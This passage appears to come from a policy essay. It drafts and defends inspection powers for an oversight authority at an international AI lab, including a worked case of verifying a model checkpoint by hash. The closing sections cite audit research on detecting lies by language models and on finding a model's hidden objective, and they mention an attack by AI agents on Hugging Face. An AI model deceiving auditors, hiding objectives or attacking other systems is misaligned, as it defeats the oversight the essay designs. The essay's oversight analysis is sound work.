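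Paragraph 5 takes the word "unannounced" from OLAF's rules and "premises" from the UN's. The European Parliament kept OLAF out of its members' offices in 2011 despite very similar wording, so paragraph 6 also overrides privileges. The right to private conversations builds on the UN bulletin's right of access to people. The bulletin also forbids reprisals against staff who cooperate, but that rule belongs elsewhere in the lab's statute.

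The authority can order a visit without a request from any government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to call for a "challenge inspection", a visit to check a suspected violation, when the suspect has a great power as its patron. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that a council of governments approve challenge inspections, and that each council member be able to veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. The treaty is meant to get rival powers to accept limits on AI worldwide, and they may not agree without a veto. Inside a single lab, a veto would let any council member protect a project it favoured.

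### Overrides, exemptions and refusals

Paragraph 6 copies the 2016 American wording, which ended the argument that the FBI's lawyers had won in 2015. It also covers contracts and privileges, which the American text doesn't mention. Congress required any exception to be in a law "enacted by Congress", and the draft requires it to be in the lab's own statute, which management can't amend because governments have agreed it. At the UN, by contrast, the Secretary-General's own bulletin sets the terms of access.

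The European Central Bank failed to exempt itself from OLAF's powers, but the UN Compensation Commission exempted its panels' reasoning by declaring it "not amenable to audit". Paragraph 7 rules out both kinds of exemption but leaves the decision with the panel. Similarly, in the US nuclear weapons programme, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right to enter the Energy Department's facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the department must respond to the board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them.

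The procedure in paragraph 8 follows the grand jury rule in section 406, with its short list of grounds and fixed deadline. The draft leaves out two of the American grounds, national security and economic interests, because at an AI lab they could cover nearly everything. It also leaves out the Homeland Security Secretary's power to stop a whole inquiry. The director must send the reasons to every board member because, under voting rules like Forethought's, one country could otherwise control what the board did with them.

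Paragraph 9 gives the authority its own lawyer, which Chicago's inspector general lacked, and standing to sue, which the head of the US Government Accountability Office lacked. It also sets a default in the authority's favour, which the American grand jury rule lacks. EU law also has a default, but it works against the investigation. If an institution or member state asks OLAF to open a case and OLAF doesn't decide within two months, the regulation treats that as a decision not to open one.

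The draft's harshest provision bans the use of a model while the lab disobeys an order. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and concludes that automatic consequences work better than discretionary penalties. A fine would work no better against an international lab than against a government department.

### A checkpoint in a partner state's data centre

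Suppose the lab is training its largest model in a partner state's data centre. The lab's staff tested one checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and approved it for internal use. The authority wants to confirm that this checkpoint is the version now in use.

A simple way to check this is to compare the tested and deployed versions cryptographically, much as OLAF does with hash values for copied disks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests this comparison, and also suggests reading the log of changes to the training code for anything unauthorised or undocumented. The authority therefore asks for the checkpoint and its training logs. Management offers a four-page summary and cites an agreement with the partner state that everything at the site is confidential.

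The table applies each wording as if the lab's founders had copied it into their statute.

| Wording | Does the right reach the checkpoint and logs? | Does the confidentiality agreement block access? | What happens after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1978 | Probably, as "other materials" available to the lab | It shouldn't, but the lawyers could argue for months | The authority reports it to the lab's director |
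| US, 2016 | Probably, for the same reason | No | The authority reports it to the lab's director |
| UN | Yes for records; the site may not count as the lab's premises | Unsettled | A demand for compliance, then an entry in the annual report |
| OLAF | Only if there is a suspicion and the lab "holds" the material | Probably not | No procedure inside the institution |
| Draft | Yes | No | Signed reasons within five days, then the tribunal |

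The summary plainly doesn't satisfy the 1978 wording, which covers "all records". The confidentiality agreement is a weaker obstacle than the secrecy laws that blocked the Justice Department's inspector general in 2015, because it is a contract and those were Acts of Congress. Even so, the FBI's lawyers had included non-disclosure agreements among the possible limits on access. The authority would probably be legally entitled to the records but still have to wait for them, since its only formal remedy is to complain to the director, who may have approved the refusal.

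The 2016 wording rules out the confidentiality argument. It adds "timely" but sets no deadline, and it doesn't improve the remedy. It also wouldn't settle whether the authority may examine the checkpoint itself or has to accept a file that management has prepared.

Under the UN wording, the authority could call the checkpoint an "asset" and wouldn't have to show that it was relevant. But the bulletin has no rule for conflicts between access and confidentiality, so the lab's own lawyers would probably decide which prevails. If they sided with management, the member states might first learn of the dispute from the annual report, by which time the lab could have finished training the model and started on the next one.

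Under OLAF's wording, the authority couldn't open an investigation for a routine comparison of two files, because that involves no suspicion of wrongdoing. If an employee had reported that someone swapped the files, the authority could act immediately and without notice, and a private confidentiality agreement would do little to stop it because the regulation is binding. The partner state could still argue that it holds the data and the lab doesn't. If a company ran the site, the authority would be better off using the rules on companies.

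Under the draft, the partner state accepted the clause before any training began there. The authority's staff can already read the logs through their standing access, so only the checkpoint is in dispute. Developers often delete intermediate checkpoints to save space, so the lab must preserve this one from the time of the request. Confidentiality isn't one of the listed grounds for refusal, so the director can't properly refuse. If the director does nothing, the authority has access after five days. If the director signs a refusal anyway and the authority challenges it the same day, the tribunal has 15 days to rule. The authority can inspect the checkpoint by day 20 unless the tribunal upholds the refusal.

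The inspection might take an afternoon. Staff go to the data centre, calculate a hash value for each of the two files, compare the values and leave without a copy of either file. Matching values show that the files are identical, but not that the original safety test was sound.

### Where copying the old wording fails

Copying whole disks, as OLAF does, would be reckless if they held the weights of a powerful model, because anyone who stole the copy could run the model. Gomez and colleagues rate technical material such as weights as the greatest security risk among the four kinds of information that auditors use. They propose a "clean room", where auditors can examine weights on computers with no outside network and no way to export data. Only technical specialists would use it, while other auditors would read policies and board papers through the normal systems.

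Inspection in place gives management more control than a copy would. Management's staff run the building, and they could load a different checkpoint from the one the authority requested. The authority would need to record hashes of the checkpoints throughout training to recognise a substitute. Clean rooms normally log everything an auditor does for security, but management could learn from those logs what the auditor was looking for. An independent custodian could keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected a theft.

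The security design could create an unintended veto over inspections. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that two-thirds of the members must agree before anyone can decrypt the model. This is a sensible protection against one country seizing it, but with nine founders, any four could prevent the authority from examining stored weights, regardless of the access clause. The authority would need its own access to a running copy, or the founders would have to agree in advance to decrypt the weights for inspections.

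An international lab would also have no Congress for the authority to complain to. Its governing board would consist of governments that want the lab to succeed, and one of them might hold a majority. These governments might be as uninterested in bad news as the UN's member states seemed during the Oil-for-Food Programme.

The tribunal is supposed to compensate for this, but the founders would have to create it, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts and the authority couldn't simply sue in the country where the lab has its headquarters. Such a tribunal is plausible, since the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests both a joint research lab and a mechanism to settle disputes. To rule within 15 days, though, the judges would have to be on call, have clearance to see secret material and know enough about AI to follow the argument. Member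 states would choose the judges, and the tribunal would have no police to enforce its rulings.

The member states' secrecy laws are probably the hardest problem. Congress could override its own statutes in 2016, but an international lab has no power to override national laws. A state that signed the draft would be promising to change its law where necessary, and some would refuse. An employee at a data centre could be prosecuted in their home country for obeying the lab's statute.

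The founders have a few ways to reduce the conflict. States could list in advance the laws they won't set aside, as the EU regulation does with its five protected laws. The list would at least be closed, and the other members could decide whether to accept it before they placed any computing in that state. A host state could also insist on security clearances for the authority's staff, provided it had to process them by a fixed date. Without a deadline, it could stall an inquiry, as Homeland Security did by withholding briefings.

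The most effective rule would bar any state that can't accept inspection from hosting training. It is also the rule the strongest members could most easily ignore. Under Forethought's plan, half the computing would be in the United States, and the lab could hardly threaten to move it.

Finally, the authority needs people who can understand what they see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Section 406 lets inspectors general hire outside experts and contract for studies, and the authority would need similar powers and much more money. Otherwise it could have every log-in the draft provides and still depend on the lab's engineers to explain the results.

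### The case for narrower access

The strongest practical objection to deep access is that each additional person who has it increases the risk of a leaked secret or a stolen model. Deep access could also make the lab harder to found, because governments might stay out or keep their best researchers and most sensitive work in national programmes that the authority couldn't inspect. A limited clause that covers the most dangerous work could therefore be more useful than a broad one that drives that work elsewhere.

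There is also evidence that auditors don't always need to see inside a model. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which METR relied only on documents, without access to the weights, to assess OpenAI's method for testing one of its models. METR's conclusions covered only that method, but they were still useful.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to a model's internal workings. When the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. When they tried to detect lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. With unfamiliar kinds of lies, deeper access didn't always help, but more computing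 power still did. The researchers suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over these resources, for instance by giving an auditor more computing power where access to the internals isn't feasible.

But their third task supports the broader clause. The auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different question, and access to the model's internals was decisive. Of the three tasks, this one most resembles a dispute with management, but the models were small classifiers built for the experiment, and the result may not hold for much larger systems. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

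The access an auditor needs depends on the problem, and nobody knows the next problem when they write the statute. In the inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, the company and the investigators settled the scope beforehand. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

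Security is a better reason to restrict how the authority handles material than to restrict what it may request. The draft already keeps weights in place and preserves secrecy rules on publication. It could add further limits without much loss, such as letting only a few named specialists examine weights, or capping their daily queries to prevent anyone from extracting a model's abilities in bulk. The tribunal would have to settle disputes about these limits, because a low enough limit would amount to denying access.

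If the founding governments insisted on a narrower text, giving up unannounced visits to ordinary offices would probably do the least harm, because standing access to the systems covers most of the same evidence. Letting management decide what is relevant would do much more harm, because management could then refuse access to any item in paragraph 1, one request at a time, without any amendment to the statute.
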